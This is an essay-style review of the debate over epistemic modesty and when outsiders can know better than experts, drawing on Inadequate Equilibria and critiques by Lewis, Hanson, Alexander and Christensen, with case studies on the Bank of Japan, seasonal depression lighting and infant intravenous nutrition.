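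These examples refute Rule M, but it is harder to find anyone who holds it, and Lewis doesn't. He accepts that people can't build an outside view without some ideas of their own about what makes someone a peer or a superior. He compares this to the way we learn much of what we know about the world from scientific instruments, though we first had to use our senses to learn to trust them. He also counts a strong forecasting record as a sign that someone's judgment is better than one's own, which is much more specific evidence than their high opinion of their own judgment. His credence of 0.1 in God also shows that modesty, as he practices it, doesn't mean polling humanity.

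Lewis asks dissenters, "How are you better?" If you say that ideological bias has misled the economists, you need some reason to think you are less prone to it. He adds that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream persecutes or misunderstands them, so having such a story may put you in a class with no better record than the one you started in. He is most suspicious when the story is so sweeping that it leaves the dissenter with no peers. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about using all the evidence, but the two differ over how good the evidence has to be.

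### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky does defer to certain people, and he explains why with a story about his colleague Anna Salamon. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He wanted to write a careful script of exercises for the leaders of local LessWrong meetups, while she wanted to improvise a session with some volunteers and see what happened. He expected an improvised session to fail, as most attempts to cure people of biases had, and thought they would learn little from one more failure. Work on the script took about two months, and it failed miserably when an experienced meetup leader tried it.

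Yudkowsky hadn't kept count of who was right when he and Salamon disagreed, so he didn't conclude that she usually was. She had understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he had judged that in such a case he was more likely to be right. It surprised him that she could be right even when his usual way of judging whom to trust favored his own opinion. Meta-rationality is his word for the ability to tell which of two people is thinking more clearly and weighing the evidence better. He concluded that his own was no better than hers, and therefore that Cowen and Hanson's finding, that something has gone wrong when people in that position keep disagreeing, applied to the two of them. After that he hesitated to disagree with her, especially once she had heard him out.

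Yudkowsky treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. He was once confident that Bostrom couldn't get anything done in academia and should leave, but Bostrom then founded a research institute that did interesting work. Yudkowsky still doubts that studying oracle AI, meaning AI that only answers questions, is useful, but he reconsiders now and then because Bostrom thinks it might be important.

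Yudkowsky argues that a general policy of modesty wouldn't have helped him with the script. Only two people knew about the argument, so there was no majority to follow, and an outsider who compared their records at teaching rationality would have backed him. This is a fair objection to following reputation, but Lewis also wants people to give weight to their peers. Even without deciding which of them was the better judge, Yudkowsky could have given Salamon a 25 percent chance of being right, and that would have been enough to justify spending an afternoon on her idea before spending two months on his.

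He generally advises spending most of your time on the question itself, less than half on how reliable you and the authorities are, and very little on how well you judge reliability. When you compare yourself with the authorities, he thinks you should trust your own judgment unless you have strong evidence, of the kind he got from Salamon, that someone else is better at such comparisons. He would still believe a physicist about photons, because he judges that the physicist knows more. But he discovered his mistake about the script because it failed within months. On a question that takes decades to settle, a person with poor judgment could follow the same advice and never get the evidence that they should stop trusting themselves.

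### Three men who thought they were Christ

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander brings up *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, a book about three men with schizophrenia on the same psychiatric ward who each believed he was Jesus. Each agreed that the other two were deluded, but none reasoned that most patients who believe this are wrong and that his own feeling of being Jesus was no better evidence than theirs.

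Alexander then imagines two of the men defending themselves with more detailed evidence. One has heard from the archangel Gabriel that he is Jesus, while the other saw the Holy Spirit descend on him as a dove. The first laughs that anyone can hallucinate a dove, and the second points out that hearing voices is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Both have broken Rule M, and it hasn't helped either of them.

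He has seen the same thing in politics. People readily agree that the media are often biased and that most partisans have a skewed picture of the world. When he suggests that they should be less certain of their own politics and read something from the other side, they reply that they get their facts from Vox, and that Vox backs everything up with real statistics and studies.

Alexander doesn't accept Rule M either. About half of Americans believe in creation, so whichever side you take on evolution, half the people with an opinion are wrong. You might answer that the best biologists are on your side, but a creationist might answer that the best preachers are on hers. Now you both belong to the group of people who think their own side is better qualified to judge, and half of that group is wrong too. Alexander thinks it is sometimes correct to reject this kind of argument. He wanted the book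 to explain when, but found only vague tips.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if someone gave it a sensible formal basis and if he saw its advocates outperform him and others and accomplish great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because modesty is supposed to keep people from harming themselves. By the same test, you could recommend buying lots of stock because Warren Buffett did and nobody ever became a billionaire by not buying stock.

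Yudkowsky also argued that his readers in particular should trust themselves, because the world would look extremely different if the average person were like Salamon, Bostrom, or someone who reads his book. Alexander accepts that the readers probably are unusual, but he compares the argument to a guide that tells people they are great at investing and comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. The guide may be right about Buffett, but anyone else who opens the package will find it just as convincing.

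One answer is that people can find out whether they are Buffett. *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, a LessWrong post, recommends making bets and recording how they turn out, and adds that this is also how you figure out whether you are Jesus. Suppose you bet that a new education company would fail because you thought its market was adequate and left no easy gains for a newcomer. If the company does well, you should trust the outside view less in that area. This answers Alexander when bets are settled soon enough to learn from. When they aren't, someone has to decide whether a good record on other questions carries over, and that takes the kind of judgment the record was supposed to test.

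### Hanson's objection and Mowshowitz's answer

In *Why Be Contrarian?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson praised Yudkowsky's account of broken institutions but said it didn't support Yudkowsky's case against modesty. People acting for themselves can often do better than official advice, for example by following a GPS instead of road signs that residents persuaded officials to put up to keep traffic away. But you can't tell which of two disagreeing experts is right just from knowing that institutions are broken.

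Hanson granted that good reasoners may have real signs of their ability, and that bad reasoners may fail to notice that they lack those signs. But he objected that Yudkowsky had offered no empirical evidence that the signs he relied on, such as knowing Bayes's rule or techniques for reducing bias, correlate with better judgment, or that they do so strongly enough to justify disagreements as big as his. Other signs might also matter, including some that Yudkowsky lacked, such as experience in the field.

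Hanson added that to pick the winner in a dispute between experts, you have to judge better than those experts, not just better than the public. This greatly weakens the argument about the average person. If you reason more carefully than 99 percent of the population, you have no advantage in a dispute among economists who do so too.

His best guess was that Yudkowsky thought his circle cared more about the truth than other people did, while the others mostly competed for status. People on many sides of many disputes say this about their opponents, and most of them must be wrong. He made an exception for people who are trying hard to make a big advance. They may do best to assume that they judge better than others within their own field, since they are much more likely to succeed if that is true. But the usefulness of the assumption is not evidence that it is correct.

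Zvi Mowshowitz's "You Have the Right to Think", written partly in reply to Hanson, lists many rights, including the right to disagree with experts who all agree and the right to ignore people who play reference class tennis. He ends by saying that by "right" he meant "duty". In the discussion under *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, he argued that experts never have to prove that being better at thinking makes them better at thinking, so it was unfair to demand this of Yudkowsky, though he accepted that the size of the effect was a legitimate question. He also argued that you can disagree with experts without being better than them, because you may have different data or have put more work into some point, and this should affect your opinion if they haven't fully taken it into account.

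Mowshowitz is right about this, but the effect may be small. Suppose the experts are 90 percent sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1. You know a fact they have overlooked, and it is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Your odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. You are less sure than the experts, but you still think they are probably right. To bring you down to 50 percent, the fact would have to be nine times as likely if the claim is false, and you would have to be right that the experts had overlooked it.

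Part of the trouble was the word "right" in Mowshowitz's list, which includes a right to go on disagreeing with someone who, you believe, has all your facts and arguments and better meta-rationality. Constantin (2017), in *the right to be wrong*, answered that if someone knows better than you in every relevant way, you are by definition more likely to be right if you listen to them. She did think people have a right to be wrong, in the sense that nobody should punish them for their mistakes, because people who fear punishment can't think critically and scientists who never risk a false hypothesis won't discover anything. But she warned that this doesn't make it a good idea to have habits that make you wrong more often. On her reading, Mowshowitz gave people good reasons to resist social pressure but no reason to expect to be right.

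### Christensen's Independence principle

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a rule he calls Independence, which is much weaker than Rule M. Under Independence, when you assess another person's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your own opinion. Without some such rule, you could dismiss anyone who disagrees with you by arguing that you are right and so they must be wrong. A layperson could dismiss every expert in a field this way.

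In his example, you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads, as you have often done before with equal success. You get $43 and she gets $45. Each of you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. But suppose you worked out your share on paper, checked it, and repeated it several ways on a calculator, always getting $43. Your friend says she did the same and always got $45. Many people feel that you should hardly lower your confidence, which seems to break the rule, since your only reason to suspect your friend appears to be your own sum.

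Christensen argues that you have another reason to favor your own answer. Two people who have been this careful will almost never get different answers, so if you do, something odd must have happened. One of you may be drunk, joking, or lying for the sake of an experiment. You can rule these out for yourself much more easily than for her. This argument doesn't depend on the figure of $43, and you could have made it before you saw the bill. It gives you little support when you have both done quick mental arithmetic, because the most likely explanation is then an ordinary slip, and you can't tell which of you made it.

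Independence therefore lets you use facts about your reasoning, but you can't assume that the reasoning was correct. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen describes this as treating yourself as a measuring device and asking how often such a device is right in such conditions. His example is Alicia, who deduces something about several people's birthdays from two facts and is 99 percent sure of it. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people reach wrong conclusions about birthdays 30 percent of the time while they feel clear-headed. She should now be only about 70 percent sure. Rechecking the deduction and finding it valid shouldn't make her more confident, even though it is valid. But she could be more confident if she learned that the drug doesn't affect reasoning about people whose names begin with K or L, and those were the people in her problem.

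The drug matters only to Alicia's credence. A sober friend with the same two facts could make the deduction and ignore the drug. Christensen uses a similar point to answer Kelly's example, in which one peer has a credence of 0.8, the other has 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. A third peer who looked at all the evidence should end up below 0.5, because she can assess it herself and sees that one person agrees with her and one doesn't. But the peer who was right should move to about 0.5, because she can't use her own answer to check itself. Lewis had argued that the correct credence can't depend on whose brain you happen to have. If Christensen is right, it can, because each person has to consider whether their own brain is reliable.

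Independence alone doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Lord's *From Independence to Conciliationism* quotes a further premise from Christensen. Under that premise, you have to move toward the other person only if your assessment, made without the disputed reasoning, gives you strong reason to think they are as likely as you are to have judged the evidence correctly.

Yudkowsky's examples do little to undermine Independence. A person who is awake may cite their steady, detailed experience as evidence, if dreams are seldom like that. The AI may cite problems it has solved that no human could solve, since it can establish this without assuming anything about what it is. An atheist can't dismiss believers on the grounds that there is no God, but may consider how they formed their belief, as Lewis did. Yudkowsky's knowledge of Bayes's rule and his practice at avoiding bias are also facts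 about his methods, so he may cite them under Independence. He may not conclude that a group of experts must have poor judgment because they are wrong about the question in dispute.

Christensen considers a remaining problem, a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what you believe. If you set aside everything the two of you disagree about, you may have no reason left to think you are the more reliable one. He answers that you will also have little reason left to think the conspiracy theorist is reliable, and that people may trust their own thinking by default until they have substantial independent reason to trust someone who disagrees. You therefore don't have to move your beliefs toward the conspiracy theorist's, but the conspiracy theorist can use the same argument to ignore you.

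Independence may also be too strict. Suppose someone asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. You nearly say first, then realize it is second. A friend who is as good at puzzles as you says first. You would suspect she fell for the trick you almost fell for, but you know it is a trick only because you trust the reasoning she disputes. People who think they have caught experts in an error often have a similar explanation of how the experts went wrong, and sometimes it is correct.

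### How much the finer evidence is worth

An invented example shows how much the quality of the evidence matters. Of 10,000 thinkers, 10 are exceptional, meaning that they can do better than the experts. All 10 feel exceptional, but so do 5 percent of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. If all you know is that you feel exceptional, the chance that you are is about 10 in 510, or 2 percent. Rule M would keep your estimate at 2 percent whatever else you learned about yourself.

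Now suppose that 60 percent of the exceptional thinkers have a record of success that others can check, such as a long list of predictions published in advance, and that only 3 percent of everyone else does. Among the people who feel exceptional, 6 of the 10 who are right have such a record, and so do about 15 of the 500 who are wrong. If you are one of these 21 people, your chance of being exceptional is about 29 percent. If you feel exceptional but have no such record, your chance is below 1 percent.

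A weaker sign, only twice as common among exceptional thinkers as among other people, raises your chance of being exceptional from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

| What you know about yourself | Chance that you are exceptional |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.1% |
| You feel exceptional | about 2% |
| You feel exceptional and have a sign twice as common among exceptional people | about 4% |
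| You feel exceptional and have a record twenty times as common among them | about 29% |
| You feel exceptional and have two independent records of that strength | about 89% |

The dispute depends on how well the finer evidence separates reliable people from unreliable ones. Men who wrongly think they are Christ are at least as likely to experience a visit from an archangel as the real Christ would be, so the visit should not make them more confident. A crackpot can say anything an exceptional thinker would say, but may find it much harder to produce the same track record. Yudkowsky was right that people who have such a record should use it as evidence. Hanson was right to ask how strong Yudkowsky's own evidence was, because knowing Bayes's rule could multiply the odds that someone is reliable by twenty or barely change them, and neither man gave a figure.

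Several weak signs that you are exceptional can add up. If six signs were independent and each was twice as common among exceptional people, together they would bring your chance of being exceptional to about 56 percent. But someone who has studied Bayes's rule has probably also read about sunk costs and practiced avoiding biases, so these may count for little more than a single sign.

The 29 percent figure is also correct only if people who wrongly feel exceptional are no more likely than other ordinary thinkers to have a good record. They probably are more likely, because a run of lucky successes can make people feel exceptional. If 6 percent of them had such a record instead of 3 percent, your chance would fall to about 17 percent.

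## When an outsider can tell that a field is failing

A person with no track record may still have good reason to doubt a field's experts if something about the field lets mistakes last. Much of *Inadequate Equilibria* is about recognizing such fields. Yudkowsky starts from financial markets, where economists can explain why amateurs should not expect to beat professionals. He then asks how far that explanation applies to medicine, research and government.

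### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

A price is efficient if you can't predict whether it will rise or fall on average. Suppose you think a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10 and a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and will otherwise stay the same. The possible rise is worth $3 on average and the possible fall costs $3, so you can't expect to make money by buying or selling. Efficiency is relative to a person, so a price can be efficient for you but not for a company director with inside information.

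Yudkowsky thinks the short-term prices of heavily traded shares are the best estimates that human civilization produces. Funds hire physics PhDs and pay them by results, which come in quickly. Anyone who finds an error can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the error. He doesn't believe he could predict a 5 percent move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months. If your uncle tripled his money on one stock, Yudkowsky assumes it was luck.

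House prices are different, because nobody can short a house. In Yudkowsky's example, a town called Boomville has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect a fall. The managers can't bet against the houses, so the optimists bid against each other until half give up. An ordinary person may be able to see that the houses are overpriced, but only people who already own one can profit by selling. Obviously underpriced houses are much rarer, because any of the managers could buy them.

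Boomville's prices are therefore inefficient but not exploitable. A person can exploit a system if they can both find its errors and gain by correcting them. People often dismiss an amateur's idea by saying that somebody would already have acted on it. This is a strong objection to a tip about Microsoft shares, but a weak one to the opinion that Boomville is too expensive.

A system is adequate if no large improvement in what it is supposed to deliver could be had for little money or effort. Medical research would be inadequate if, for example, there were an obvious untried way to save ten thousand lives for $100,000. People in an inadequate system may still compete fiercely, but for grants, jobs and publications rather than for such improvements. Yudkowsky warns newcomers against the "free energy fallacy", in which they see an organization doing its official job badly and expect to take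 it over by doing that job better. Its leaders won their positions by being good at something else, and the newcomers would have to beat them at that. They may only be able to get better results for themselves, outside the organization.

### Why mistakes last

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of lasting failure into three broad groups. In one, the decision-makers gain little from being right. The governors of the Bank of Japan received no bonus if the economy grew by a trillion dollars, and nobody else could set the country's monetary policy. Alexander illustrates their incentives on Slate Star Codex with made-up scores. A central banker who keeps money tight, the respectable policy, scores 10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. One who creates a lot of money also scores 10 for a boom but loses 10 for a collapse, because everyone will say he should have known better.

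Suppose tight money gives a 40 percent chance of a boom and loose money a 65 percent chance. Loose money is better for the country. But the banker can expect 4 points from tight money and only 3 from loose money, so he keeps money tight. He would switch only if loose money gave more than a 70 percent chance of a boom.

In another group of cases, somebody has the necessary knowledge but can't get it to the people who need it. Economists explain this with used cars. A sound car may be worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell whether it is sound may offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so the cars still for sale are worse on average, and buyers offer even less. An expert with an urgent warning has the same problem as the owner of a sound car, because cranks also call their warnings urgent. Alexander imagines ten thousand parents whose babies are getting the wrong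 intravenous food. If a tenth of them read about the condition, and a tenth of those can tell a sound warning from a bogus one, a hundred parents are left to put pressure on the regulator.

The last group consists of bad equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities look there when they hire, and universities look there because the best researchers publish there. A university that ignored prestige would get weaker staff, and a young researcher who ignored it might not get a job. Even if they all preferred a different system, none of them could switch alone. Sometimes they do switch together. Yudkowsky mentions whole editorial boards that resigned from expensive journals and started new ones, and their fields followed them.

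These causes explain how a mistake could last, but they don't show that anyone has made one. Yudkowsky accepts this about the Bank of Japan. Given its incentives, he would not have been surprised to find it competent, or very surprised to find it incompetent. He needed arguments about monetary policy as evidence that it was wrong.

### Citations and prestige

Yudkowsky uses a simple model of academic research to show how a valuable project can go undone. In the model, each project needs a researcher and a grantmaker. The researchers want citations, and one of them will take any visible opportunity to earn two citations per day of work, such as 80 citations for a 40-day project. That rate is far better than the usual return, which he guesses might be ten citations for a year's work, but it only has to be high enough that some researcher is sure to want the project.

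In the first version of the model, the grantmakers are entirely benevolent. They will fund anything that produces a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, for $100. A QALY is a year of life in good health, or a longer period in worse health. A project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar can still go undone if it would earn researchers too few citations. But one researcher who cares more about QALYs than citations can take it on, because the grantmakers will fund it. A second such researcher could then do the next best project, which might produce 500 QALYs per dollar.

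Yudkowsky then supposes that the grantmakers want prestige and will pay $50,000 to have their name linked with Stephen Hawking's. He measures prestige in microhawkings, or millionths of that link's value, so a dollar has to buy at least 20 of them. In this scenario, a project that would produce 100 QALYs per dollar but little prestige and few citations needs both an altruistic grantmaker and a qualified, altruistic researcher, and an altruist in either role can't find a partner.

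The table applies both of these thresholds, two citations per workday and 20 microhawkings per dollar, to three invented projects.

| Citations per workday | Microhawkings per dollar | QALYs per dollar | What it takes to get the project done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0.001 | Nothing unusual |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,000 | One altruistic researcher |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | An altruistic researcher and an altruistic grantmaker who find each other |

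If one researcher in a hundred and one grantmaker in a hundred were altruists, one random meeting in ten thousand would bring two altruists together. But a foundation could attract the right researchers by advertising for neglected projects, and the worst waste would then disappear. Yudkowsky admits that pieces of the argument are missing, because universities match researchers with money much less smoothly than a stock market matches buyers with sellers. His numbers are illustrative and don't show how often real research gets stuck in this way.

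### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of knowing better than an institution was his view that the Bank of Japan created too little money. When people spend less, employers tend to lay off workers instead of cutting wages, so a shortage of money can leave a country producing less than it could. Yudkowsky was choosing a side in a dispute between experts. He relied on bloggers including the economist Scott Sumner, and other prominent economists, including Ben Bernanke, had criticized the Bank on similar grounds.

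In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP, which is output adjusted for inflation, had been falling and immediately began to grow by 2.3 percent. Alexander repeated on Slate Star Codex that the economy had instantly improved, and Aaronson also treated the case as one where a blogger was right and the Bank was wrong.

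Some early readers were less sure. One commented on the Effective Altruism Forum post of Yudkowsky's chapter that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind 2.0 percent in the United States, and that unemployment had never risen above 5.6 percent. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. There was also no sustained inflation until 2022, although the Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent a year.

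The economists Hausman and Wieland (2015) had already found that the new policy weakened the yen and raised share prices but had small effects outside financial markets. They put growth between late 2012 and mid-2015 at 0.9 percent a year.

In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its own record. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, its governor, Kazuo Ueda (2024), said that Japan had suffered from a chronic shortage of demand, which the easing since 2013 had helped to relieve. He called the easing's effect on economic activity and prices positive "to some extent". In *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) reported for Reuters that the Bank had found that the easing was not effective enough to anchor inflation at 2 percent, and that its huge purchases of government bonds had distorted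 the bond market.

According to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024), the Bank estimated that the policy had raised GDP by between 1.3 and 1.8 percent. If GDP was higher by that much, on average, for ten years, an economy of roughly $5 trillion would have gained about $650 billion to $900 billion in total. This rough estimate, which relies on the Bank's assessment of itself, is large but less than the trillions that Yudkowsky said the old policy was costing.

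In his reply to Barnett, Sumner also thought "trillions" was excessive, but he still believed the new policy had raised output for a time. He pointed to rising share prices, falling unemployment, and a shrinking workforce that would otherwise have slowed growth. Yudkowsky's defenders can add that the Bank never achieved the inflation its critics wanted, so nobody knows what a bolder policy would have done. But if so, Yudkowsky could not cite the results as proof that he had been right.

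He probably picked the better side on whether Japan needed more money. But he overstated how much difference it would make, and then misreported the outcome, which he could have looked up. An outsider may find it easier to tell which expert is right than to tell how much the answer matters.

### Brighter lights for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. Spending an hour a day at a small lightbox hadn't helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had. He concluded that she might need more light and spent about $600 on 130 bright LED bulbs for their home. After two winters, her crippling depression seemed to have gone, though she was mostly cured in the first winter and only partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

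This time the outsider came up with the answer himself, but he needed no new theory, because everyone knew that sunlight worked. The standard treatment is half an hour at 10,000 lux (lux measures how brightly light falls on a surface). The light in Yudkowsky's apartment was about 2,000 lux all day. If the effect depends on brightness multiplied by time, ten hours at home would provide four times the standard dose.

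Before he put up the bulbs, he searched online for any report of someone trying this. Later he bought a used book of research papers on the disorder for $6. He found no experiment that used much brighter or longer light than a lightbox provides, but he was not highly confident that nobody had ever done one.

One patient's result, when she knows which treatment she is getting, is weak evidence that the treatment works for others, especially since depression can vary from winter to winter. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases where other treatments had failed.

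Lewis could accept most of this. He thinks people often know better than anyone else what has helped them, and gives the example of someone who says a diet cured their back pain. He becomes much more skeptical when that person recommends the diet to everyone or concludes that doctors know nothing about backs. In this case Yudkowsky is really arguing against someone who would not have bought the bulbs at all, because they assume doctors would already be recommending them if they worked.

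### The fat in infants' intravenous food

Some babies are born with too little working intestine and have to receive their food through a vein. For decades, American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat in this food, and many of the babies developed liver damage. Yudkowsky quotes a trial in babies who already had such damage. Of the 42 who received fish oil instead, three died and one needed a liver transplant, about 10 percent in total. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, twelve died and six needed a transplant, about 37 percent in total.

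As late as 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, had not approved the fish-oil product, Omegaven, and a doctor needed special permission to give it to a baby. The FDA approved it in 2018 for children who already had liver damage from intravenous feeding. The approval supports Yudkowsky's complaint about those children. His view that the fat in all intravenous food should match the fat in breast milk goes further than the approval.

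The people who found the answer worked in hospitals, and Yudkowsky only had to notice that they were right. In 2002 the pharmacist Kathleen Gura had a patient who was doing badly on the standard food, and almost everyone she asked told her nothing could be done. One doctor had heard of Omegaven, a European product, and Gura got emergency permission from the FDA to try it. She later did more than anyone to get it approved.

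His earlier medical example was infections from the tubes that hospitals insert into large veins. These killed 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included handwashing could prevent at least half of them. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals were taking more of these precautions and the infections had fallen by 43 percent. Both failures killed many people, and people inside medicine identified and slowly corrected them.

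The cause can also be harder to identify than the failure. Yudkowsky's explanation of the babies' deaths involves journals, universities, doctors' training and the FDA. In a comment on Aaronson's review, Douglas Knight suggested that the biggest problem was probably the manufacturer's decision not to apply for approval in the United States. An outsider could therefore correctly conclude that babies were getting the wrong fat but still be mistaken about the reason.

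### Choosing experts and replacing them

Yudkowsky worked out one of these three answers himself and took the other two from experts. He thinks people should expect to take answers from experts much more often than they work them out. He compares this to a race, where picking the likely winner from four runners is far easier than winning. He suggests that a person may substantially improve on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work each time. About once a year, they may combine existing ideas into something that works better for them than the standard solution. They can pick a side in a dispute between experts more often, if they can follow the arguments.

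Someone who only wants to pick a side will still find it hard to answer Lewis's question to dissenters, "How are you better?" A critic may show that economists make poor predictions. But unless the critic makes better ones, this removes only one of the economists' advantages, and they still know more economics.

Lewis adds that experts can still be more reliable than a critic even if they have a serious fault that the critic lacks. Drug companies look for evidence that will help them sell their products, but that evidence is easier to get when a drug works, so their research still tends to favor drugs that do. And a critic who is more reliable than the official experts may not be more reliable than everyone else. If professional philosophers had gone badly wrong about consciousness, the best people to consult might be intelligent people outside universities who had thought hard about it.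 The critic would then need to explain why those people also disagreed with him.

Yudkowsky's opinion about Japan does well on this last point, because economists of high standing shared it. But other economists disagreed, and Lewis doesn't think an amateur can settle such a dispute. He gives the example of someone who becomes confident in one school of thought after studying macroeconomics for months. Economists who have studied it for years are still divided, so one more amateur on either side hardly changes the balance of opinion. Yudkowsky had a better reason for trusting certain bloggers, having seen them make correct predictions. Lewis would count such a record in their favor, but Yudkowsky doesn't list the predictions, so a reader can't tell how strong this evidence was.

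Lewis distinguishes an absence of expertise from an error of expertise. Expertise is absent when nobody has looked at a question carefully, even though it seems to belong to an established field. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine by itself. An outsider may be able to catch up with them on nicotine fairly quickly, though Lewis warns that a few specialists scattered across neighboring fields may know more.

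To claim an error of expertise is to argue that people have studied the question but something about their field has led them away from the truth. Lewis's example is free will. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to think that free will is incompatible with a world in which earlier causes determine everything. Someone who is sure there is no God might therefore discount their opinion. But the remaining philosophers don't all agree, so this doesn't justify great confidence in the opposite view.

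The light bulbs fit Lewis's first description, since Yudkowsky suspected that nobody had tried the obvious experiment. His criticism of the Bank of Japan fits the second, although he accused one committee of error, not economists in general. The babies' food fits neither very well. The specialists who had tested fish oil knew what to do, but hospitals and regulators were slow to act. Someone who deferred to those specialists would have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion. The case gives us good reason not to assume that standard practice reflects the best available knowledge, but little reason to think that outsiders can outthink the experts.

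### Plain stupidity and false alarms

Aaronson doubted that most failures need such elaborate explanations. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, he found that about two thirds of the time the cause was what he called an "empty skull", meaning one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. He didn't think he or his friends would have been as obstinate in the same job. His estimate comes from his own experience, and people who have just lost an argument with an official may judge the official's reasons unfairly. Still, if he is even partly right, outsiders can't find failing institutions just by looking for bad incentives, because people in key positions can act foolishly under good incentives or do the right thing under bad ones.

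Japan provides some support for this. The Bank of Japan changed course when it got a new governor. As far as anyone reports, he was no more likely than his predecessors to receive a bonus for economic growth. But Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was also putting unusually strong pressure on the Bank, so the new governor may not have been the only cause.

Yudkowsky himself warned that a careless critic will find inadequacy everywhere, because every institution has some fault and anyone can turn a fault into a story about why its experts are wrong. He suggests testing such stories against other facts. For example, some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from a hospital in Boston when it was illegal to sell it across state lines. This makes it unlikely that the babies died because parents secretly don't care much about newborns.

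Yudkowsky had made this kind of mistake about physics. After reading attacks on string theory, he suspected that theoretical physicists could no longer reliably predict new kinds of particles, and he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson. By then, experiments had ruled out 90 percent of its possible masses. Suppose you had originally given odds of 9 to 1 that it existed, and thought all of those masses equally likely. If it existed, it had only a one in ten chance of escaping detection so far, so your odds should fall to 0.9 to 1, slightly worse than even. The bet therefore made sense only if you had started out no more than about 90 percent confident that the physicists were right. They found the particle in the remaining range, and Yudkowsky concluded that they deserved more trust than he had given them.

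In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (2017), he predicted that some readers would use the book's terminology as their next set of excuses. He had no reliable exercises for teaching the skill, but he advised people to bet on everything they could and to ask insiders what had gone wrong when they tried to reform an institution.

A reader who replied to that chapter thought it left out the most important quantity. Yudkowsky explains why society might fail to adopt a good idea, but a person with an untried idea needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that society hasn't adopted it. This depends on what fraction of the ideas that look good are good.

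Someone looking for a good untried idea can do better in a healthier field than in a badly inadequate one. Suppose the inadequate field has 1,000 promising ideas, of which only 20 would work, and it has adopted 10 of those 20. Then 10 of the remaining 990 ideas are good, or about 1 percent. If 300 of the healthier field's 1,000 promising ideas would work and it has adopted 270 of them, then 30 of the remaining 730 are good, or about 4 percent.

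Even then, 24 out of 25 attempts would fail, so the cost of each one matters. At a 4 percent chance of success, a $600 experiment with light bulbs makes sense if a cure is worth more than about $15,000. At a 1 percent chance, the cure would have to be worth more than $60,000. A couple who would otherwise send one partner to Chile for four months every year might reasonably buy the bulbs at either chance of success, even if they doubted the idea would work.

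## Hero licensing: evidence or status?

In "Hero Licensing", Yudkowsky argues that he could reasonably have given himself a one in ten chance of an outstanding success in a field where he had no record. This is bolder than buying $600 worth of light bulbs on a 4 percent chance of a cure, which doesn't require someone to think they are exceptional. The piece is a dialogue set in a park in 2010, when he has just begun his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Pat Modesto, an invented critic who knows Harry Potter fan fiction well, thinks he is being irrational. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from four years later, already knows how the story did.

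### Two estimates for one story

By the start of 2014, the stranger says, the story is half a million words long and still unfinished. It has more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net, and at least 15 million page views. Fans have recorded an audiobook and translated the story into many languages, and it has brought an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist to MIRI's workshops. The stranger asks the Yudkowsky of 2010 how likely a success at least that good would be. Yudkowsky says about 10 percent. Pat says that even 0.1 percent would be extremely generous.

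Yudkowsky finds his figure by imagining bets. He would gladly bet $1 on the story's success against Pat's $20, a bet that breaks even if the chance of success is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. He would start to feel nervous about betting against the story if he had to risk $4 to win $1, which breaks even at a 20 percent chance of success. He picks something near the geometric mean of the two odds, about 9 to 1 against success, which is a 10 percent chance. He has thought about the story for a long time, and he trusts his practice at betting to turn the resulting feeling into a number without listing the reasons for and against.

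Pat starts by estimating the number of serious rivals. About 90 percent of the 500,000 stories are bad, and 90 percent of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000. Pat grants that Yudkowsky could get into the top tenth of these, so his chance of being the best is 1 in 500. Pat then halves that to 1 in 1,000 to allow for other websites, which have fewer but better stories.

The two figures are for different events. Yudkowsky's 10 percent covers any outcome he would value as much as the one the stranger described, while Pat's figure is the chance of writing the best Harry Potter story. A story with half as many reviews that drew five gifted mathematicians to MIRI might count as a success under Yudkowsky's estimate but not under Pat's.

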